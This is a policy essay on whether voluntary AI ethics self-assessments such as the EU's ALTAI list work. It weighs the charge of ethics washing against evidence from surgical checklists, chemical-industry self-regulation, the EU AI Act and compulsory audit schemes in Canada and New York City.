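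Later research has broadened the evidence more than it has strengthened it. For example, Deng, Balayn and colleagues' 2026 review found growth in policies and toolkits, which is mostly evidence of the second kind.

Some successes probably go unreported. A company that cancels a product after an internal review seldom announces it, because customers would learn that it nearly sold them something harmful. Companies could also be making small fixes that nobody writes up. But a research team that had improved its system because of ALTAI would have good reason to publish that, so the lack of clear examples among the published assessments is some evidence that large improvements are rare.

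### What surgery learned from its checklists

Researchers have measured the effects of completing a checklist in surgery, but not in AI. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and checks whether the patient has received antibiotics.

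Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi, London and Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the checklist's introduction with 3,955 who had it afterwards. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used health records from 101 hospitals that the province had encouraged to adopt checklists. They compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with the three months after.

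| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

If the checklist caused all of the large improvement in the eight hospitals, it prevented about seven deaths and 40 cases with complications per 1,000 patients. In Ontario, the odds of death fell by 9%, with an uncertainty range from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. That range is consistent with a worthwhile benefit, but not with anything close to the halving of deaths in the earlier study.

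The 2009 study may have overstated the effect. It had no comparison group, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were collecting data. Ontario's patients also started with a lower risk of death, which left less room for improvement, and three months may be too short for a team to change its habits.

In his editorial *The Checklist Conundrum*, the surgeon Lucian Leape (2014) wrote that many teams in Ontario had probably not really used the checklist, although the hospitals reported almost universal compliance. A nurse can tick every box without speaking to the surgeon. The eight hospitals had introduced the checklist with local leaders and training, whereas Ontario's had no standard team training programme. If Leape is right, the reported compliance was a poor measure of whether teams were having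 the conversations the checklist was meant to start.

A later trial supports the view that the surgical checklist can work. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced it at two Norwegian hospitals one surgical specialty at a time, in random order, to compare specialties that already had it with those still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. Because the order was random, a general improvement in the hospitals is a much less likely explanation for the fall in complications.

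Research on introducing checklists in hospitals points to conditions much like those in AI companies. Surgeons at first refused to use the checklists. According to the studies that Madaio and colleagues review, checklists worked better when they matched people's roles, fitted existing routines and made it easier for junior staff to speak up. A checklist that lets a nurse halt an operation gives the nurse some of the power of the veto recommended at Rakova and colleagues' workshop.

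AI ethics checklists differ from surgical ones, mostly in ways that make it harder for them to work. Surgical teams repeat similar operations thousands of times, and surgeons already agree on much of their checklist. If a patient has not received antibiotics, somebody can give them within minutes. An AI team that learns from ALTAI that its data under-represent some group may need months to correct this, and its members may disagree about what a fair result would be.

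Hospitals also find out quickly whether they have failed, because they record deaths, and most complications appear within a month. An unfair hiring model may turn away good applicants for years without anyone noticing, and those applicants aren't the company's customers. Madaio and colleagues therefore think structural engineering is a closer parallel. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure the people responsible for a building have met and discussed its risks, some of which nobody could have listed in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work either, partly because buildings take so long to fail.

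## The charge of ethics washing

Few published assessments have led to documented improvements in AI systems, and some critics think improvement was never the aim. They call voluntary AI ethics "ethics washing", after greenwashing, in which a company advertises more concern for the environment than its actions show.

### Three accusations under one name

Critics use the phrase for at least three accusations, and each needs different evidence.

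| Accusation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company claims a virtue it lacks | Its conduct falls short of what it advertises | It keeps the commitment when that is expensive, for example by delaying a launch |
| Industry uses voluntary ethics to delay law | Internal documents state this aim, or lawmakers wait for a voluntary scheme | Lawmakers legislate just as fast, or build the law on the scheme |
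| Companies shape the standard itself | Demanding passages disappear at companies' request | Such passages survive companies' objections, or other people removed them |

Lobbyists' influence on a checklist doesn't make everyone who uses it guilty of ethics washing. Even if lobbyists had written every question in ALTAI, a hospital that answered honestly and told nobody would not be claiming to be ethical.

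*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting sufficiently in line with it. The definition leaves out intentions because outsiders can observe only behaviour. Under it, a company that behaves badly but never signals a commitment to ethics is not ethics washing.

Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing give as an example an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid volunteers who would have met four times a year, and Google's developers could have ignored their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of criticism of its membership.

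Biddle and colleagues suggest asking whether an ethics office can refuse a project, whether it has ever done so, and whether its budget is large enough for the work. An office with real power can still be part of ethics washing if managers skip its reviews whenever a deadline is close. The same questions apply to an ALTAI assessment. If nobody is allowed to delay a product because of a low score, a company that advertises the assessment is claiming to do more than it does.

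In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people from industry, activism and research, and found that firms use ethics in considerably different ways. The accusation of ethics washing therefore has to be tested company by company.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the AI HLEG, uses five narrower terms. "Bluewashing" means misleading claims or superficial measures that make a company look more ethical than it is, and "ethics lobbying" means using ethics to delay, weaken or avoid good laws. These match the first two accusations. In "ethics shopping", a company picks whichever principles justify what it already does. "Ethics dumping" means doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, and "ethics shirking" means making less effort in places where a company expects less return from behaving well. None of the five quite covers the main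 complaint about the EU guidelines, that companies helped write a voluntary standard.

### Who wrote the EU guidelines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the AI HLEG and became its best-known critic. He called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" in *AI at the service of society*, slides for a panel at the European Parliament in March 2019. When the Commission published the guidelines the following month, he wrote in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that they were a compromise he was not proud of, but that they were still the best text on the subject in the world.

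Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reports that 23 of the group's 52 experts came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, and that lobbying associations brought industry's total to 26. The group had four experts in ethics, and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, also thought that industry dominated it, and noted that it included no academic expert on data protection.

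The numbers alone don't show that companies controlled the text. The group also had to advise the Commission on investment, which is a good reason to include businesses. Members who work for the same kind of employer can disagree. The account of what happened to the "red lines" is better evidence of company control.

The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, identifying people automatically by their faces, and using AI without telling people they are dealing with it. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor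 "non-negotiable". It refers instead to "concerns" and to tensions between principles, which organisations should weigh up and document.

Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology association DIGITALEUROPE, as a leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl both lost the dispute, but they witnessed it firsthand and their accounts agree. According to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data. The declarations could have helped outsiders judge possible conflicts of interest.

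Academics, rather than industry, pushed for one of the deletions. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people or develop consciousness. Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the group if it stayed in. The section was cut to a footnote, which records that some members took these risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta point out that Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics, but an academic with no company ties could easily have thought these risks unrealistic in 2019.

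Other members defended the result or took a middle position. Floridi argued that the guidelines were the closest thing the EU had to an authoritative public standard for AI. Companies could now adopt them instead of inventing their own principles, so ethics shopping would at least be easier to spot. Access Now, a digital rights group that receives some funding from technology companies, also had a seat among the experts. Its representative Daniel Leufer said the group had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines, but was "not an anti-tech lobby either".

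In extracts that appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger also calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He argues that good, robust AI can help an untrustworthy company behave unethically more effectively. This is a fair criticism of any checklist that examines a system but not its purpose. An employer could build an accurate, secure and well-documented system for identifying workers who might join a union. The separate fundamental rights assessment should stop that project, if the employer does one.

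There is good evidence that companies shaped the standard on the red lines. ALTAI has the same gap as the guidelines behind it. Whatever an organisation answers, the tool produces scores and recommendations, but never a result that rules out building the system.

### Ethics as a substitute for law

Metzinger's second complaint was that industry cultivates ethical debates "to buy time". Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on passages that the group did not adopt, endorsed this claim. Prolonging the debate lets companies operate for longer without new legal duties.

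Wagner (2018) made a similar argument in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, before the guidelines existed. He wrote that policymakers agreed something must be done about technology but disagreed on what, and that ethics offered them an easy option. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethical the company was. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which she blamed on the British government.

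Wagner also found the Commission's plan to base ethics guidelines on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights confused. People can already claim those rights, but if a company treats them as ethical aims, the guidelines offer no legal remedy to a person whose rights it violates. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without specifying what would trigger them. Wagner concluded that the guidelines would become binding only if enough companies violated them.

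He did not reject voluntary ethics altogether, and set six minimum conditions for taking an approach seriously. ALTAI's record against them is mixed:

- **Early and regular involvement of the people concerned.** Stakeholders commented on the pilot list, but an organisation can complete ALTAI without consulting anyone its system affects.
- **Independent external oversight.** ALTAI has none.
- **Transparent decisions.** Neither the answers nor the scoring formula is public.
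- **A stable, justified list of standards.** The seven requirements meet this condition fairly well.
- **No replacement of fundamental rights by ethics.** Organisations can skip the rights assessment.
- **A clear relationship to existing law.** The experts improved this after the pilot, but only partly.

There is some evidence that the guidelines delayed the discussion of regulation. The AI HLEG also had to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, and Klöver and Fanta report that it suspended this work in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. The work was still on hold about five months later, when the guidelines came out in April 2019. DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws, benefited from the pause, but the AI HLEG could have paused simply because it had too much to do.

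The accusation is weaker over a longer period. The European Commission credits the seven requirements with guiding its legislative steps, and the EU later passed binding rules in the AI Act. Still, in 2020 two ethicists from the expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it wrote its policy paper on AI that February. Voluntary ethics did not prevent a law in Europe. It may have delayed or weakened one, but nobody can know what the Commission would have proposed without the guidelines.

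### The case against dismissing ethics

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agrees that companies use the word "ethics" to argue for weak regulation, but thinks critics of this practice have wrongly come to dismiss ethics itself. Some treat moral philosophy as a cover for bad conduct, while others see it as a rival to democratic politics or as too remote from practical problems to be useful. Bietti argues that these critics confuse moral philosophy, which is a way of reasoning, with the boards and schemes that companies have set up in its name.

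Bietti argues that moral philosophy helps people evaluate competing policies, including self-regulation. Anyone who accuses a company of ethics washing relies on moral philosophy too, because the accusation assumes some view of how the company should have behaved. A good checklist question, such as whether people with disabilities can use a product, is also still worth asking even if one manufacturer cynically ticks "yes" without checking.

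Her argument is a much better defense of ethics as a subject than of any particular checklist. A company's critics can accept all of it and still want someone to check the company's answers on its checklist.

### When a label informs outsiders

Suppose a careless company considers advertising that it has assessed its AI against ethical requirements. The label would bring a benefit *B* in sales and goodwill, and obtaining it would cost *c*. With probability *p*, somebody would discover that the company is careless, which would cost it a penalty *F* in fines and lost business. On average the company gains *B* − *c* − *pF*, so the label deters it only if

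*B* < *c* + *pF*.

If *B* = 100, *c* = 10 and *F* = 500, the condition is 100 < 10 + 500*p*, so *p* must exceed 0.18. If an inspector who examines a careless company recognises it as careless 60% of the time, inspectors would have to examine more than 30% of the companies with the label. A heavier penalty reduces the number of inspections needed. With *F* = 5,000, *p* only has to exceed 0.018.

The label must also be worthwhile for careful companies. If they face the same costs, they will take it only if their risk of wrongly failing an inspection is below 18%. So inspectors have to catch more than 18% of the careless companies while failing fewer than 18% of the careful ones. That could be difficult for a requirement such as transparency, on which the assessors of the Norwegian marketplace's recommender disagreed widely.

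Nobody checks an organisation's ALTAI answers or penalises wrong ones. The expected penalty, *pF*, is therefore close to zero, and a careless company is deterred from seeking the label only if completing the form costs more than the label brings in. Careless companies can also complete the form more cheaply than careful ones, whereas a useful label should cost more for companies that don't deserve it.

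Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies are careful. If all 1,000 advertise an assessment, a customer learns nothing from the advertising, because the chance that any one of them is careful is still 30%. If all the careful companies but only 70 of the 700 careless ones advertise one, the chance that an advertiser is careful rises to 300 in 370, or 81%.

Customers who notice that every company has the label will stop paying extra for it, so *B* falls for everyone.

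This model leaves out companies that would never make a false claim and companies that are careless without knowing it, so a real label might work somewhat better or worse than calculated.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry ran a comparable programme, Responsible Care, for years, and researchers could measure its results because US factories must report their toxic emissions. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

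King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes an industry association whose members all had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and submitted the results with its chief executive's signature. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a programme to save office paper could count. At the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

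King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product. Members polluted more than comparable companies in 1990 and then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise progress even as it fell further behind non-members.

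The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between facilities. They therefore urged caution about whether the programme did harm, but were more confident that it brought no improvement. They also acknowledged that members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier.

They call the programme a possible "smoke screen". Without it, each company would have responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could have learned from the differences. A common code made good and bad companies look alike. In an interview for the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox doubted the value of a programme with few costs and no enforcement. In the model, such a programme has a low *c* and a *pF* near zero.

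Later researchers disputed the method more than the conclusion. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that the more cautious comparison relied on the few plants whose membership changed, and that the production figures were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

They also dealt more carefully with companies' reasons for joining. If local regulators put pressure on a plant in New Jersey, the company that owns it is more likely to join the programme, which also enrols the company's plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly change pollution in Louisiana, so any difference there is better evidence of the programme's own effect. In the published version of their study, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants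 was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

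A programme that reduced accidents did more than generate publicity, even if its members polluted more. A plausible explanation is that companies use good advice on preventing explosions because an explosion destroys their own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. An AI checklist might likewise help most with failures that hurt the company, such as a product that stops working, and least with those that mainly hurt others, such as a hiring model's unnoticed rejection of good applicants.

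Outside checks did not clearly improve the programme. The association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification should make non-compliance more likely to be detected, but that does not deter a company that loses little by failing. It also does little for the environment if auditors check procedures and the codes set no pollution targets.

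In *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), the American Chemistry Council still reports favourable figures, including a 6% cut in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and third-party audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. The 6% may be accurate, but without the figure for non-members, a reader can't tell whether the programme contributed to the reduction.

The programme may have done more for the industry's reputation than for its emissions. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* examines how an accident at one chemical company harms other chemical companies. This harm increased after a major industry crisis and decreased once the companies had formed their self-regulatory body, though fading memories of the crisis could also have contributed to the decrease.

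Evidence about motive is rare, but some exists for Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Givel, who used the association's once-confidential documents to argue that the program was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The public debate about AI ethics washing has mostly lacked such documents.

### Which claims regulators can punish

Regulators have acted against false claims about AI, usually ones that could be tested. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, finalised an order against IntelliVision. The company had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias, and the FTC alleged that it lacked adequate evidence for this. In August 2025 the FTC finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, testing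 showed 53% accuracy on general-purpose text.

Both orders prohibit the companies from making such claims without evidence. Neither imposed a fine, though a company that breaks its order can be fined later. A first false claim may therefore bring little penalty beyond bad publicity.

The claim "We assessed our system with the EU's list" is harder to attack, because it is true even if the company clicked through the form without thinking. A regulator would have to show that customers took it to mean something more, for instance that the system is fair. The company could answer that the experts warn in their disclaimer against reading the results that way.

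### Whether confidential results make good publicity

Defenders of ALTAI can reply that it is poorly suited to publicity. The results are confidential, companies get no badge to display, and some published scores, such as the Norwegian marketplace's, are unflattering. The software vendor 2021.AI promoted its ALTAI product, but in doing so it made no claim about the ethics of its own AI.

A company that mainly wanted to look good could write its own principles in a week, without having to answer awkward questions about them. This is a good reply to the accusation that companies use ALTAI to appear more ethical than they are. Published examples of companies advertising their ALTAI scores would weaken the reply, but the known assessments come mostly from research papers.

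Confidentiality can also help a company that wants publicity. The company can announce that it completed the assessment, keep the diagram private, and let customers assume the result was good.

The reply does not rebut the accusation of delay, because a trade association can point to a voluntary list as a reason to postpone legislation even if none of its members ever completes it. DIGITALEUROPE's promotion of the pilot list fits Floridi's definition of ethics lobbying, but is also consistent with an honest belief that good practice and existing law were enough.

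## What EU law took from the voluntary list

Wagner and Metzinger had warned that voluntary ethics would replace law. The EU still passed a law, and the officials who drafted it started from the same seven requirements as the checklist. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes some of the list's topics compulsory for some AI systems, but they remain voluntary for most.

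### How the pilot became an argument for legislation

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* in February 2020, five months before ALTAI. The paper reported as a "key result" of the pilot that existing law already reflected a number of the seven requirements, but that transparency, traceability and human oversight were "not specifically covered under current legislation in many economic sectors".

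Traceability means that someone can reconstruct how a system reached a decision. For example, discrimination law forbids a bank to reject a loan application because of the applicant's ethnic origin, but if software made the decision and the bank kept no record of how it works, the applicant may be unable to prove discrimination. The European Commission worried that people in such cases would have rights but no access to the evidence they would need in court.

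The pilot collected feedback on whether questions were clear, which makes it an odd source for a finding about gaps in the law. The most likely explanation is that companies complained about overlap with existing rules, and their complaints also showed what those rules did not cover. The Commission did not say how many participants pointed to each gap, or in which sectors. It also wrote that over 350 organisations had "tested this assessment list and sent feedback", a stronger claim than "participated", the word it used that July. The finding is plausible, but a legal comparison of sectors would have supported it better than the number of participants does.

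The Commission's second argument was that member states had begun to act separately. Denmark had launched a prototype data ethics seal, Malta had a voluntary certification system for AI, and a German commission had called for five levels of regulation. A company selling across Europe could have faced a different scheme in each country, so voluntary labels became one of the reasons for a common law.

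According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), most businesses agreed with most public authorities, academics and non-governmental organisations that existing law had gaps or that new legislation was needed, though the majority among businesses was smaller. This is evidence against the idea that industry as a whole used ethics to prevent a law, but it is weaker evidence about the companies and associations that lobbied hardest.

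### The label that lost

Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission compared five policies in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021):

- Option 1 was a voluntary EU label for trustworthy AI.
- Option 2 was a series of separate laws for particular uses.
- Option 3 was a set of binding requirements for high-risk systems.
- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for all other systems.
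- Option 4 was binding requirements for every AI system.

The label would have been much stricter than ALTAI. A company could choose whether to join, but the rules would bind it once it joined. It would assess its own system, "possibly based on the ALTAI self-assessment tool", and a national authority would check compliance with the requirements and keep monitoring the system after launch. If the company had supplied misleading information, the authority could suspend the label and, in serious or repeated cases, impose a fine.

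With inspections and fines behind it, the label could have deterred careless companies from claiming it and become a fairly honest signal.

A careless company could stay out of a voluntary label. The Commission mentions recruitment software that would be unprofitable if its provider had to stop it from discriminating against women. The provider could choose not to apply for the label, and employers could go on buying the software, whereas a binding rule forces the provider to fix the product or withdraw it.

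The Commission rated each option against four objectives. It judged the label no better than doing nothing at protecting safety and rights, providing legal certainty, or improving enforcement. It rated the label slightly better on the fourth objective, a single European market, because customers could recognise the same label everywhere. But governments that found the label too weak might still pass their own laws and split the market again. The Commission rated Option 3+ better than doing nothing on all four objectives and chose it.

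The label would not burden small firms or discourage innovation, because companies would join only if they expected the benefits to exceed the costs. The Commission saw a chance that the label would become so common that every seller would have to meet its standard, though it considered this "by no means certain".

### How many companies would have used it

The Commission did not forecast what share of AI systems would carry the label. It estimated the total cost to companies at between zero, if no systems carried it, and about €3 billion, if all did. It reasoned that the share would be below 100%, because makers of industrial systems gain little from public trust. If people generally recognised the label, it expected the share to exceed that of high-risk systems, which it estimated at 5% to 15% of all applications.

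Even 5% would be high compared with the known uptake of ALTAI, which has a few dozen documented uses. The comparison somewhat understates the label's likely appeal, since ALTAI gives companies nothing to show their customers. Still, ALTAI had been available for nine months when the Commission published its assessment, and a count of completed lists would have given some indication of how many companies assess themselves when they don't have to.

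The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4%, to an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. It expected a labelled system to cost about the same as one under binding rules, so cost per system did not decide the choice between them. But under the label, some companies with dangerous products would pay nothing, because they would not join, while others with harmless products would pay to improve their reputation.

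This reasoning is sound and agrees with the evidence on self-selection, but the Commission had no results from a working AI label to support it. The ratings were the Commission's own judgements about a law it wanted to propose.

The Commission's case against a label for low-risk systems was weaker. In the public consultation, 50.5% of respondents found such a label useful or very useful and 34% disagreed. Ministries from 14 member states had called for a voluntary label, and the European Parliament envisaged one for low-risk systems. The Commission described the reactions as mixed. It also objected that the label could be too complex and costly for small firms, that it would require standards for a huge variety of systems, and that customers might confuse it with the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules.

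### From seven requirements to articles of law

The Commission reduced the experts' seven requirements to five: data quality and governance, documentation and traceability, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy with robustness and security. It left out privacy because the GDPR already covered it. It treated non-discrimination largely as a question about data, and accountability as a duty to keep documents.

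EU law dropped environmental and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act" and too difficult to put into practice. The objection is fair for social well-being. The academics who assessed the melanoma tool answered two questions on society with the same empty phrase, which would have been little use to an inspector. But a company can measure how much electricity its system uses, so vagueness is a poor reason for leaving out energy.

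The Commission also left out redress, expecting existing law and a separate liability initiative to help people harmed by AI. It proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, although the EU's revised product liability rules now cover software.

The matches in this table are approximate because the final Act does not follow the list's headings. The articles apply to high-risk systems unless noted otherwise.

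| Requirement in the list | Closest articles in the AI Act | What became binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | 14 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it |
| Technical robustness and safety | 9, 15 | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | 10 | Quality and management of data; privacy itself stays mostly with the GDPR |
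| Transparency | 12, 13, 50 | Automatic logs and instructions for users; under Article 50, disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes whether or not the system is high-risk |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10, 27 | Checks for bias in data; some users must assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 95 | Nothing specific; Article 95 encourages voluntary codes |
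| Accountability | 11, 17, 43 | Technical documents, quality management and a conformity assessment |

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) explicitly draws on the experts' 2019 ethics guidelines. Under one recital, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account, and *Recital 27* lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles. Recitals explain a law's purpose but create no duties, so a company can't break the law by ignoring the guidelines.

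Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give the companies that buy them information about the systems' capabilities and limits. The Norwegian marketplace's assessment failed for lack of such information. Article 13 would probably not cover the marketplace's product recommender, though, because recommending used goods is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and certain private companies, such as banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to carry out a fundamental rights assessment, a step that ALTAI's users could skip. The Commission had considered adding such an assessment and decided against it, but Parliament and the Council put one in the Act.

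The law also brought back the red lines that had disappeared from the guidelines. In its impact assessment, the European Commission wrote of "clear red lines" and proposed banning general-purpose social scoring by public authorities. It noted that the expert group had recommended a similar ban in June 2019, two months after the guidelines came out. It rejected other bans that campaigners wanted, including one on predictive policing. Unlike ALTAI, Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices. Since 2 December 2026, that list has included AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

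### What stayed voluntary

If the Commission's estimate was right, 85% to 95% of AI applications fall outside the high-risk rules. Their providers still have a few duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and general-purpose models have their own rules. Otherwise, these providers can choose whether to follow the high-risk requirements.

The Act encourages codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk. According to Mishcon de Reya's text of *Recital 165*, these codes should help providers apply some or all of the high-risk requirements, adapted to the system's purpose and lower risk. Article 95, which Springlex reproduces, lets one code cover several systems with similar purposes. Codes can also cover subjects that the binding rules omit, such as environmental impact, so a company that wants to use ALTAI can still do so through a code.

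The Commission had planned to require companies to complete the code's self-assessment before advertising that they followed it, and to treat false claims as an unfair commercial practice. ALTAI has no such safeguard. The safeguard helps against companies that lie about following a code but not against those that never adopt one, which is why the Commission rejected the label for high-risk systems.

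The Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, softened this duty by requiring only measures that support such understanding. An organisation that offers its staff a course may now comply, even if few of them learn much from it.

### When the high-risk duties begin

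The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before most of those rules would have applied. The current dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education or credit. The original date was 2 August 2026.
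- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. The original date was 2 August 2027.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards for how companies should comply were late, and so were the national bodies that supervise and assess companies. A voluntary list can avoid both problems because no company can fail it, so it doesn't need an agreed test of "robust".

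Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly later. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### Whether obligation cures the weaknesses of self-assessment

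A legal duty should at least get companies to do the assessments. It does not by itself make their answers accurate, and much of the AI Act still relies on companies to assess themselves. The Commission's plan required an outside assessment for AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, and for systems that identify people remotely in public places. Providers would run their own "internal checks" on most other high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit. The Commission acknowledged that independent assessors would protect fundamental rights more effectively, but they would also cost more. It estimated that reviewing the documents alone would cost €3,000 to €7,500 per system.

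Unlike a company using ALTAI, the provider must keep evidence that an authority can demand, and it may not sell a system that fails the assessment. Nobody can yet measure how well these duties work, because they have not started. Canada and New York City already have compulsory schemes, and the Commission cited early versions of both in its impact assessment.

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. It is an online questionnaire much like ALTAI, but the government publishes the scoring method, and the score assigns the system to one of four impact levels with different requirements. From the second level up, qualified experts must review the system, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. Departments must also publish the results. These requirements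 improve on ALTAI, but they give officials a new reason to choose answers that produce a low score.

By spring 2024, Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, had compiled a register of 303 automated tools, nearly all in the federal government. Departments had published about 20 assessments. The other tools may not have needed one, because the duty excludes older systems and tools that play no part in decisions about people. But each department decides for itself whether the duty applies, and outsiders seldom see how it decided.

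New York City's Local Law 144 goes further and requires an outside bias audit. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission one every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

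For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, to test how much a job seeker could find. The students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%).

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true. The compliance rate would be 9% if 200 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 90% if only 20 did.

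The people being assessed decide whether the assessment applies to them, as they did with the screening questions in the Human Brain Project's survey. Making an assessment compulsory shifts the temptation to give a convenient answer from the ethics questions to the question of whether the rules apply.

Enforcement in New York did little to counter this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Penalties start at $500 and can accumulate daily, so a long violation could become expensive if the agency detects it.

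The EU partly addresses the problem of scope. A provider whose system is on the high-risk list may decide that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. The provider must then document its reasons, show them to an authority on request and register the system in a public database. The Commission tried to abolish this registration in the Omnibus, but according to Cooley, Parliament and the Council refused. They did simplify it, deleting, among other entries, the summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The public will be able to see that a company has claimed an exemption, but only the authorities will be able to request its reasons.

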